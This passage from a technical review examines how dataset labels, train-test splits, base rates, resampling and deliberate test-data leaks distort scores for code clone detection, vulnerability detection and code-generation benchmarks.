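Some of these losses may come from BigCloneBench's labels. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) traced how the benchmark's builders made them. Judges read individual methods and decided whether each contained a given functionality, such as copying a file, even if that was a minor part of what the method did. The builders then automatically labelled every pair of methods that shared a functionality as a clone, and no one checked the pairs. For "Copy File" alone, 3,090 methods produced about 4.8 million clone pairs. One method that uploads a file to a server is listed under both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server", so it is labelled a clone of methods that have little in common with each other.

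About 95% of the clone pairs in BigCloneBench belong to the category with the least textual similarity, which researchers use to test whether a detector understands what code does. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul judged a sample of 406 such pairs and estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in the population they sampled don't share the same main functionality. They estimate that this problem could affect the results of 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed. BigCloneBench's builders meant it to measure how many textual clones a tool finds, not to train neural networks, and the criticism doesn't apply to the use they intended.

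BigCloneBench's labels also make the re-splitting results harder to interpret. If two methods count as clones because each copies a file at some point, a detector can predict the label only if it has learned that file copying is one of the 43 functionalities on the builders' list. Even a detector that judged program behaviour perfectly would fail if file copying were missing from the training data. Some of the drop in performance that Kitsios and colleagues measured on BigCloneBench may therefore reflect its labels rather than weak detectors. This problem is less likely to affect Liu and colleagues' result, because each OJClone program as a whole solves one exercise.

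### Unfamiliar projects

In vulnerability detection, the project is the natural unit to hold out. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, used BigVul, a dataset of about 189,000 functions from 310 projects. They set aside randomly chosen projects until they had at least 10,000 functions for a cross-project test. They drew another 10,000 functions at random from the remaining projects for a mixed-project test, and trained on most of the rest. They evaluated each trained model on both tests.

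Steenhoek and colleagues found that F1 was 0.11 lower on the cross-project test on average, and 0.32 lower in the worst case. The training was identical for both scores, so it can't explain the gap. They repeated the procedure with five different draws, which makes it less likely that the held-out projects were just harder. They suspect that the models rely partly on a project's style and naming conventions.

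More varied training data didn't help here, though it had helped Liu and colleagues' clone detectors. Models trained on 76,000 functions from Chrome alone did as well on other projects as models trained on as many functions from about 50 projects.

The size of the gap depends on the model. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) reports the same comparison on BigVul for several detectors. LineVul's score fell from 84% to 71% and UniXcoder's from 86% to 77%. DeepDFA, which analyzes how values move through a function, fell only from 70% to 69%. This small drop shows that DeepDFA depends little on familiar projects, but UniXcoder still scored highest of the three on unfamiliar ones.

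*JavaVulBench* (2026) found the same pattern in Java. UniXcoder's F1 was 0.45 with a random split and 0.30 when the test projects were absent from the training data, and GraphCodeBERT's fell from 0.34 to 0.26. CodeBERT's F1 fell to zero because it flagged no functions as vulnerable at the standard threshold of 0.5. This is partly a result of the threshold, since a model can rank vulnerable functions above harmless ones and still score them all below 0.5.

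### Learning from the future

A split by project still ignores dates. Suppose a developer notices that five functions lack the same safety check and repairs all five in one commit. A random split might put four of the vulnerable versions in the training set and the fifth in the test set. The test is then easier because the model has learned from four labelled examples of the mistake it must find. Someone running a detector before the repair would have had none of those labels, which exist only because the developer found the problem. Ding and colleagues found many such commits spread across the training and test sets of existing datasets. They call this "time travel", and add that a random split can also put the repaired version of a function in the training set and its older, vulnerable version in the test set.

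A chronological split avoids this by training on the oldest items and testing on the newest. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, found that none of 18 earlier papers on writing comments or naming functions had used one. They built a dataset of Java code with training examples from before 2019, validation examples from 2019 and test examples from 2020, and compared this split with a random split and a split by project.

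Nie and colleagues made all three training sets the same size. For each pair of splits, they scored the models on test items that belonged to both, so a difference in score could not come from one test set being easier. They found that the choice of split could reverse the ranking of two models, so a random split can distort comparisons between models as well as inflate their scores slightly.

Splitting data by date alone doesn't remove copied code, as Allamanis points out. A developer can paste an old function into a new file, and the split will treat it as new code.

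### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues applied several repairs at once when they built PrimeVul in 2024. They proceeded as follows:

1. They merged the functions from four datasets, including BigVul, that take their labels from vulnerability-fixing commits.
2. They stripped out spaces and line breaks and removed every function that was then identical to another. In BigVul's usual split, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set. In another of the four, CVEfixes, the figure was 18.9%. In PrimeVul it is zero.
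3. They relabelled the functions by two stricter rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that the fixing commit changed, or if the public National Vulnerability Database names it. It also counts if the database names its file and the commit changed no other function there. When three of the researchers checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the database rule were right. An earlier check of BigVul had found 25%.
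4. They sorted the functions by commit date, with the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit stayed together.

They then fine-tuned five models on each dataset. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
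| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |

Ding and colleagues' headline example is StarCoder2's fall from 68% to 3%. This overstates the effect of the better test, because the model that scored 3% was trained on BigVul's labels, most of which are wrong. In the last column, which gives a fairer comparison, StarCoder2 scored 18%, still a loss of 50 points. The other four models lost between 42 and 48 points.

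The comparison doesn't show which change caused the loss, because the new labels, the removal of copies and the split by date were introduced together, and the share of vulnerable functions also fell. The effect of exact copies can still be roughly estimated. If StarCoder2's precision and recall on BigVul were both 68%, and it caught every vulnerable test function with a copy in training, its F1 without those functions would still have been about 63%. Exact copies therefore probably explain no more than about 5 of the 50 points. Near-copies with a few changed names could explain more, but PrimeVul's procedure doesn't detect them.

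The labels are a more likely cause. If three quarters of the "vulnerable" functions in BigVul aren't vulnerable, a model with an F1 of 68% must be predicting something else, perhaps which kinds of function developers tend to edit in a security fix. A model gains much less from predicting that with PrimeVul's labels. Measuring each effect would require making the repairs one at a time, for example by splitting BigVul by date while keeping its old labels. Testing every combination of the three repairs would take eight versions of the dataset.

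In 2024, Ding and colleagues also found that models mostly failed to distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. The two versions in each pair shared at least 80% of their text, and a model had to label both correctly. StarCoder2, fine-tuned on PrimeVul, did so for 2.3% of pairs and labelled both versions harmless in 88%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right, while random guessing got 22.7%.

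Some low scores on PrimeVul reflect missing context rather than poor models, because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code elsewhere, such as whether the caller has already checked the input. Ding and colleagues concede that even a person may be unable to judge a function in isolation, and recommend that future tests include more of the surrounding code.

### Whether a cross-project split is too harsh

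A company can train a vulnerability detector on its own code, so a test on unfamiliar projects leaves out information that the detector would have in use there. Steenhoek and colleagues see their 0.11 gap partly as a reason to train a custom model for each project, and Allamanis accepts that deployed tools often learn from the code base they work on.

Nie and colleagues answer by matching each split to a use. Their example is a programmer who wants a model to write missing comments:

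- If she has commented part of her project and wants comments for the rest, the model can learn from the finished part. A random split imitates this.
- If her project has no comments at all, the model has to learn from other projects, so a split by project is right.
- If she wants suggestions as she writes new functions, the model can learn from everything written so far, in her project and elsewhere. This calls for a split by date.

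The objection is right that a cross-project split isn't the correct test for every tool. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) likewise concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. But a random split is still unsuitable for vulnerability detection, even for a tool built for a single project. In practice, such a tool can learn only from the project's past, while a random split also trains it on labels that wouldn't exist yet. The realistic test is to train the tool on the project's older code and test it on the newer code.

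Even then, the tool can learn from its own project only if the project has enough known vulnerabilities to serve as labels. Many projects probably have few or none, and for them the cross-project score is the relevant one. Clone detectors can also lack relevant training examples. Kitsios and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's developers, who searched for copies of a newly discovered flaw. A detector can't have trained on clones of a flaw that no one had found yet.

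A gap between mixed-project and cross-project scores is also hard to interpret by itself. A model may score higher on the mixed-project split because it has learned a project's conventions, which would be useful to a company, or because it recognizes duplicated functions, which helps only on a faulty test. BigVul contains enough duplicates that both explanations are plausible. Comparing the two splits after removing the duplicates would help to separate these explanations.

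### Pretraining ignores the split

None of these splits affects pretraining data, so even a split by date offers limited protection against leakage. It guarantees only that the test functions are newer than the fine-tuning examples. PrimeVul's functions come from public code in datasets that appeared between 2020 and 2023, and StarCoder2 came out in 2024, so its pretraining data could include even the newest test functions and the later repairs to them.

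Seeing a function in pretraining helps a model less directly than seeing it labelled "vulnerable", but it could still affect a comparison between models. *JavaVulBench* attributes CodeBERT's score of zero on new projects to their use of library functions that are mostly missing from its pretraining data. If that explanation is right, a model pretrained on those libraries would have had an advantage under the same split.

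Re-splitting helps even less when evaluators do no fine-tuning, because a model that answers HumanEval or SWE-bench tasks straight from a prompt has no separate training set to rearrange. BigCloneBench has also appeared in pretraining data, so even with a careful split by functionality, a pretrained model may already have been trained on some of the test items.

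## Experiments that change the mix of cases

Splitting a dataset differently changes which functions a model trains on, but often leaves the share of vulnerable functions in the test set (the base rate) almost unchanged. In Devign that share is about 45%, far above what a security team would find in a real project. To test a detector at a realistic base rate, researchers can remove vulnerable functions from an existing test set, which changes only the base rate. Alternatively, they can collect all the code in real files, which also adds harmless functions of kinds the detector has never seen. The best-known experiments used the second method, so the base rate is only one reason the detectors' scores fell.

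### From balanced tests to real files

Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues built the ReVeal dataset for *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) from security patches to Chromium and Debian's Linux kernel. They kept every function in the patched files, which gave them 18,169 functions, 9.16% of them labeled vulnerable. The share in a whole project would be lower, because ReVeal leaves out files that never needed a security patch.

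They then ran four published detectors on ReVeal and on the Devign data. The detectors' F1 scores were on average 73% below the published scores with their original training, and 54% below after retraining. The precision of one detector, VulDeePecker, fell from a published 87% to 11% on ReVeal, or 18% after retraining.

Later papers often attribute the 73% to data imbalance, but other things changed too. Much of the code behind the published scores was artificial, and 67% of VulDeePecker's samples were duplicates. A simple neural detector by Russell and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because it was tested on two datasets that are both 45% vulnerable. Its F1 fell from a published 84% on Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, to 46% after retraining on the Devign data.

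The base rate also mattered. Chakraborty and colleagues rebuilt Devign, the detector that came with the dataset of the same name. Their version had an F1 of 57% on the Devign dataset and 17% on ReVeal without retraining. Solving the base-rate formula for the detector's false-positive rate on each dataset makes it possible to calculate the F1 it would have had at the other dataset's base rate.

| Detector's behaviour | F1 at 45% vulnerable | F1 at 9% vulnerable |
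|---|---|---|
| As on the Devign data (recall 63%, false-positive rate 44%) | 57% (measured) | 21% |
| As on ReVeal (recall 37%, false-positive rate 31%) | 42% | 17% (measured) |

The change in base rate accounts for between 26 and 36 of the 40 points lost, depending on whether the base rate or the detector's performance is changed first. The rest comes from worse detection in unfamiliar projects. But the Devign detector was weak from the start, since it did no better on either dataset than a program that flagged every function, which would have an F1 of 62% on the Devign data and 17% on ReVeal.

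A survey by She and colleagues describes a similar experiment with a larger fall in F1, from above 90% on balanced data to 18.47% when 6% of the cases are vulnerable. Recall in the second case is 91.24%. The survey attributes these figures to Chakraborty and colleagues, but their 2020 paper does not contain them. Even if the figures are right, they imply a precision of about 10% and a false-positive rate of about 51% on the imbalanced data. A detector with that recall and false-positive rate would have an F1 of about 75% on balanced data, so the change in base rate could explain the fall from 75% to 18%, but not the fall from above 90% to 75%.

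*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports even larger drops on a later dataset, Real-Vul. Among the four detectors tested, the largest drops were 95 points in precision and 91 points in F1.

### Every commit in a project

Some vulnerability detectors classify each commit as a developer submits it, rather than finished functions. Earlier tests of these detectors contained only commits that introduced or fixed a vulnerability. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) added ordinary commits that do neither, for a total of over a million commits from FFmpeg and the Linux kernel. In the Linux test set, this cut the share of commits that introduced a vulnerability from about 35% to 0.6%.

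They trained eight detectors on the narrow mix and tested them on both mixes, though one needed too much computing power for the Linux data. On Linux, the average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.805 to 0.017. Much of this fall is automatic, because a random ranking scores roughly the base rate on this measure, and that also fell, from about 0.35 to 0.006.

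The area under the ROC curve separates the two causes better. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen dangerous commit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. The area fell from 0.853 to 0.681, and guessing gives 0.5. The detectors therefore lost about half of their advantage over guessing because they are worse at telling dangerous commits from ordinary ones than from fixes. Training on the full mix did not help on Linux, where the average was 0.641 and two neural detectors labelled almost every commit harmless.

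Realistic tests can mislabel dangerous commits as harmless, because nobody can check a million commits by hand. Nguyen and colleagues had to assume that a commit is harmless if no one has linked it to a vulnerability. If a detector finds a flaw that is still undiscovered, the test counts it as a false alarm. The Linux test set has only 922 known dangerous commits among 158,000, so a few hundred undiscovered ones could make a good detector look much less precise than it is.

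### Resampling the training data

Imbalance causes problems in training as well as in testing. A model trained on nine harmless functions for every vulnerable one may learn to flag almost nothing. After retraining on ReVeal, Russell and colleagues' detector detected only 11% of the vulnerable functions.

Resampling changes the proportions that the model learns from. Suppose the training set has 900 harmless functions and 100 vulnerable ones. Random undersampling deletes 800 of the harmless functions, which balances the classes but discards most of the data. Random oversampling keeps everything and repeats vulnerable functions until there are 900. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new examples instead of repeating old ones. It represents each function as a list of numbers, picks a vulnerable function, finds its nearest vulnerable neighbours and adds a point somewhere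 on the line between that function and one of the neighbours. The new point doesn't correspond to any code that someone could run.

Researchers have to split the data before they resample it. Suppose a team first duplicates each vulnerable function until there are nine copies of it, and then moves a random 20% of everything into the test set. For any vulnerable function in the test set, the chance that the other eight copies are also there is 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million. Almost every vulnerable test function therefore has an identical copy in the training set, while the harmless ones have none. A model could score almost perfectly by memorising the vulnerable functions and labelling everything else as harmless. Half of the test set would also be vulnerable, so the score would suffer from an unrealistic base rate as well as leakage. SMOTE causes a similar leak if it runs before the split,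 because it may create training points by blending in functions that end up in the test set.

Chakraborty and colleagues used SMOTE to resample only the training data for their own detector. On ReVeal, recall rose from 15% to 61%, precision fell from 46% to 31%, and F1 rose from 22% to 41%. The false-positive rate, calculated with the base-rate formula, rose from about 2% to 14%. SMOTE made the detector flag far more functions, which is an improvement only for users who can tolerate the extra false alarms.

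*Does data sampling improve deep learning-based vulnerability detection?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison of four detectors on three datasets, with and without six kinds of resampling, and repeated each experiment on 20 random splits. Yang, Wang and colleagues too resampled only after splitting. The simplest method, repeating the raw code of vulnerable functions, gave the best F1 in seven of the eight cases with imbalanced data and generally beat SMOTE. Undersampling usually gave the best recall.

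Their ROC figures help show whether resampling made the detectors better or just more likely to flag code. Two of the detectors, LineVul and IVDetect, performed badly on imbalanced data, and oversampling improved them a great deal. On BigVul, LineVul's F1 rose from 0.005 to 0.406 and its ROC area from 0.55 to 0.75. For the other two detectors, F1 also rose, but the ROC area changed by between −0.02 and +0.05. Lowering their threshold could probably have produced much of the same gain. Even with oversampling, the code that most influenced LineVul's correct alarms on BigVul was outside the vulnerable lines for 59% of those alarms.

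The gains on BigVul may also be partly due to leakage. A random split of that dataset leaves copies of some vulnerable test functions in the training set, and repeating those functions during training makes them easier to memorise. Nguyen and colleagues, who split their commits by date, found that oversampling, undersampling, SMOTE and two other remedies didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Their data were also far more imbalanced, so the split may not be why their results differ.

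*An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies for imbalance on nine datasets. The remedies included loss functions that change how heavily training penalises each kind of error. Some of these loss functions improved precision and others improved recall, while random oversampling improved F1 the most. No remedy was best on every metric, as one would expect if much of their effect is to trade off missed vulnerabilities against false alarms.

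### A cap on false alarms

Resampling can raise F1 just by making a detector flag more code, so it helps to compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. Ding and colleagues propose doing this with the Vulnerability Detection Score, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its false-positive rate is capped at 0.5%. Lower scores are better, and the base rate doesn't affect them.

For example, a project with 10,000 functions and a base rate of 3% has 300 vulnerable functions and 9,700 harmless ones. The cap allows at most 48 false alarms. A detector with a score of 90% misses 270 of the vulnerable functions and finds 30, so 38% of its alarms are right. One with a score of 50% finds 150, and 76% of its alarms are right.

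The score needs a large test set, since 0.5% of 200 harmless functions is only one function. It also requires a detector that gives each function a number, because a chat model that answers only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" has no threshold to adjust.

### Vulnerable functions and their repaired versions

PrimeVul's other test pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and is suitable for chat models. A model that flags almost everything can get a high F1 score, but it fails this test because it also flags the repaired versions.

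Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave such pairs to 68 language models, asked about each function three times and took the majority answer. The table gives results for five of the models on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Flags only the vulnerable version (correct) | Flags both | Flags neither | Flags only the repaired version | F1 |
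|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 0.52 |

Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.2 both have an F1 of 0.67, but Grok gets more than twice as many pairs right. A program that flagged every function would have the same F1. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 correlated at 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with the share it got right.

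The share of correct pairs can also mislead, because a model that labelled each function by coin toss would get 25% of pairs right and 25% exactly backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones, which equals recall minus the false-positive rate on repaired functions. The difference is 22 points for Grok, 16 for Claude Opus, and 9 for both GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. For 37 of the 68 models, it is indistinguishable from zero.

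The models' written answers may not reflect all the information they extract from the code. For six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. It ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of matched length, whereas the models' answers did so in 50% to 57% of pairs. However, the classifier may partly have learned to recognize code that patches often add, such as an extra check.

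An earlier paper, *TREAT* (2025), reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right, while none of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 68 models, which did not include GPT-4.1, exceeded 27%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with *TREAT*'s own results for single functions, where the most accurate model reached 69.5%, because a model that gets 90.8% of pairs right must be right about at least 90.8% of the functions in them. Showing the model both versions of a function at once could explain the gap, since it would make the task much easier. Without such an explanation, the result is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 had solved the problem.

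### Language models at realistic base rates

Repaired functions are the hardest harmless cases to classify, so false-positive rates from paired tests are probably higher than those on ordinary code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for leading general models on a function-level test. If 3% of functions were vulnerable, a model with those rates would have a precision of 6% to 17%, even if it detected every vulnerable function.

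The paper argues for specialised security models, and the one it tested did best, with a precision of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9.7%. These figures imply a recall of about 84% and a test set in which roughly half the cases were vulnerable. If 3% of cases were vulnerable, the same model would have a precision of 21%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) tested models directly on an imbalanced set in several languages. UniXcoder, a small fine-tuned model, had the best F1, 0.46, ahead of all the large language models. A classifier using an OpenAI embedding model had a recall of 70% and a precision of 29%. Its published error rates imply that about 17% of the functions were vulnerable, which is still several times the share in PrimeVul. If 3% were vulnerable, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

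*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested only vulnerable functions. Precision was therefore 100% by construction, as the paper acknowledges, and a program that flagged every function would have had a perfect score. Such a test can measure recall but not the rate of false alarms.

These calculations apply to models that judge a function by reading it, and the models tested are no longer the newest. An agent that runs the program to confirm a suspected flaw before reporting it might raise far fewer false alarms. Its precision would still depend on the base rate, so its developers would need to measure its false-positive rate on ordinary code.

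### The case for balanced tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* argues that balanced tests are a fair way to compare models because the score reflects how well a model tells the classes apart rather than how common each class is. Balanced tests also measure recall more precisely. If a team can label only 1,000 functions and the base rate is 3%, a realistic sample contains about 30 vulnerable ones, and a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A balanced sample of the same size contains 500 vulnerable functions, which reduces the standard error to under 2 points.

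This defence is sound if the evaluators report recall and the false-positive rate separately and draw the harmless functions from ordinary code, but not if they rank detectors by F1 alone. Suppose detector A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and detector B has 60% and 3%. On a balanced test, A has the higher F1, at 0.86 against 0.74. At a base rate of 3%, B has the higher F1, at 0.47 against 0.22. A balanced test can therefore rank detectors wrongly for real use, even if nobody treats its scores as a forecast of field performance.

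### Benchmarks without classes

Some kinds of task can dominate the average score on a bug-fixing benchmark, even though it has no positive and negative cases. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 231 (46%) come from Django and 75 from SymPy, while two come from the plotting library Seaborn and one from the web framework Flask. If a model resolves 80% of the Django tasks and 50% of the others, it scores 64%, the same as a model that resolves 64% of both groups. For a programmer who doesn't work on Django, the second model is 14 points better, but only separate scores for each repository would show this.

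Giving all 12 repositories equal weight would lower the first model's score to 52.5%, but it would also make the single Flask task count as much as all 231 Django tasks. A score based on so few tasks is mostly noise, and even for a repository with 22 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. It is safer to report one score for Django and one for the other repositories combined, with the number of tasks in each group.

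The tasks are also unevenly distributed by difficulty. The developers OpenAI hired to screen them estimated that about 39% would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 9% would take over an hour. A model that went from solving none of the long tasks to solving all of them would gain 9 percentage points, although such tasks may take up much of a programmer's week.

The same arithmetic limits how much a small change in the task list can change a score. Leaving out 16 tasks, as Epoch AI does, could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved all the others and none of those 16. In practice the effect is much smaller. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving them out changes the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

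All 500 tasks are in Python. Reweighting them can correct for too many Django tasks or too few hard ones, but it can't produce a score for Java or Rust. That requires tasks in those languages. Each language also needs its own score, because an average across languages would again depend on how many tasks are in each.

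## Experiments that leak test data on purpose

Some researchers leak test data on purpose to measure how much a leak adds to a model's score, which re-splitting a dataset or changing its mix of cases can't show. They add test items to the training data of one model, train a second model without them, and compare the scores. If the models differ in no other way, the leak must have caused any gap too large to be due to chance.

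### Leaks during fine-tuning

Evertz and colleagues did this for vulnerability detection with Devign, PrimeVul and a third dataset, DiverseVul:

1. They put 60% of each dataset into a training set and 20% each into a validation set and a test set.
2. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, an open language model for code, on the training set and measured its F1 on the test set.
3. For each dataset they fine-tuned five more models for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), after adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data.
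4. They compared these models' F1 with the first model's.

F1 rose almost linearly with the share of test data that was leaked. Leaking the first 20% added 0.08 to 0.11, about as much as Steenhoek and colleagues' detectors lost on unfamiliar projects. The weighted-average formula predicts a straight line if a model learns the leaked items and gains nothing on the rest. If F1 behaved like a simple average, the model would have scored 0.40 to 0.55 higher on leaked functions than on the others.

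The model's exposure to test data was heavy, though. In the 20% condition, about one training example in 16 was a test item, and the model saw each of them ten times with its label. Evertz and colleagues call their measurements illustrative lower bounds, but they look more like an upper estimate for a leak into pretraining. The same team found no sign that the commercial models they probed had memorised PrimeVul.

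Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, leaked between 25% and 100% of a code-generation benchmark, either HumanEval or MBPP (a set of basic Python problems), into the fine-tuning data of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Scores on the leaked benchmark generally rose with the share leaked, but scores on the other did not. They also had a language model rewrite each problem with a new story around the same algorithm. For example, a problem about splitting a string into words became one about social media posts. The leak raised the pass@3 of Llama 3.2 1B from 22% to 82% on the original problems, but its score on the rewritten ones fell from 17% to 13%, which shows that it had learned to answer the leaked problems without getting better at programming.

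One of the models Chen, Pusarla and Ray tested, DeepSeek-Coder, got worse when a quarter of the benchmark leaked. They suspect that it had already overfitted to the benchmark before the experiment. If so, the supposedly clean model in such a comparison is already contaminated, and the comparison underestimates the effect of the leak.

Fewer passes can also inflate scores. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) fine-tuned ten models on five benchmarks for either one epoch or three, and accuracy rose significantly in the vast majority of cases. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), training on three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 10.8 points over a model trained only on clean data. Eighty times as much clean data raised it by 18.7 points, so a few thousand leaked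 examples produced more than half that gain.

### Disguised copies

Developers often filter their training data by deleting any text that shares a long string with a test item. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 words in a row, and GPT-4's for 50 characters. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether leaked test items could get past such filters. They had a strong language model reword each item, ran a filter on the result, and had the model reword it again if the filter caught it. In a school mathematics problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". For HumanEval, they changed names, coding style and implementation, or translated the Python solutions into other programming languages. They then fine-tuned two sizes of CodeLlama on these altered versions and measured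 pass@1 on the original HumanEval.

| Fine-tuning data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval, translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval, translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval, reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% at the time, so a disguised leak put a much smaller model ahead of it. The table compares each model with the original CodeLlama, not with a CodeLlama fine-tuned on as many unrelated problems, so some of the gain may come from additional training on coding problems rather than from the leak. This matters most for the translations into C, where the gain is only 12 to 13 points.

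Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used better controls in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on duplicates of half of MBPP and tested it on both halves. Training on exact copies raised its score by 16.6 points on the leaked half and 2.4 points on the other half. Training on versions with the same content in different words raised the scores by 8.7 and 7.2 points, and raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%. Training on problems that were similar but not duplicates added only 2.4 points on MBPP. Each half has only about 210 problems, so a gain of 7 points could be due to chance. Olmo 3's original training data also already contained inexact duplicates of every MBPP test problem.

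Their second experiment added duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles based on stories, to the fine-tuning data. The rate was estimated from real training data, at about 4 duplicates of each leaked puzzle per 10,000 examples. After ten epochs, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher than their clean counterparts on the *other* half, which had no duplicates in the added data. For Olmo 3, the gap arose partly because the clean model got worse. The duplicates also made up 5% of all the fine-tuning examples, because 125 puzzles leaked at once.

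If a disguised leak also raises scores on items that didn't leak, the weighted-average formula underestimates the inflation, because the "clean" score is inflated too.

### How often and how early a model sees an item

Fine-tuning puts the leak at the end of training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied leaks in pretraining in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They trained models from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the data. Some questions appeared more often than others, and 10,000 never appeared. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest models, each trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. This is the ratio given by the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a rule for dividing computing power between model size and data.

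| Times the question appeared | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 52% |
| 4 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 57% | 82% |
| 144 | 96% | 95% |

Larger models gained more from a few repetitions of the test data. More training data reduced this gain. When the small model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, even 12 appearances of the test data made no detectable difference.

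The reason is that models forget the leaked questions as training continues. In another run, Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked questions into one early stretch of training. The advantage peaked during that stretch and then shrank. After five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, it had vanished even for questions that had appeared 144 times. Forgetting levelled off when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the experiment and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training.

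Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, but about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

They offer a partial explanation that makes it possible to estimate forgetting in models too expensive to retrain. At each step, the usual training method shrinks all the model's weights slightly before adding a new update. If γ is the learning rate and λ the "weight decay" setting, an update made at step *s* still has this share of its original size at step *t*:

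$$w = \prod_{i=s+1}^{t} (1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With γλ = 0.00003, for example, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues treat *w* as a cautious estimate of what remains. By this measure, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate does not show that Llama 3 has forgotten the other 90%. It is also a heuristic, since early data can influence the direction of all later training.

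Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer from memory than programming tasks, because a model only has to pick the right option. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested written answers by adding up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. One copy made the solutions easier for most models to predict, but up to ten copies added almost no correct answers. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. Long solutions were harder to reproduce, especially when the model chose its words with some randomness, because one departure from the memorised text can ruin the rest.

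The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems. This seems to conflict with the CodeLlama results, where wording mattered much less. A likely explanation is that Schaeffer and colleagues' models were so small that they could solve almost none of the problems without the leak, so they could only reproduce memorized solutions. CodeLlama could already program, so it could probably adapt a solution it had been trained on.

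### Whether later training removes a leak

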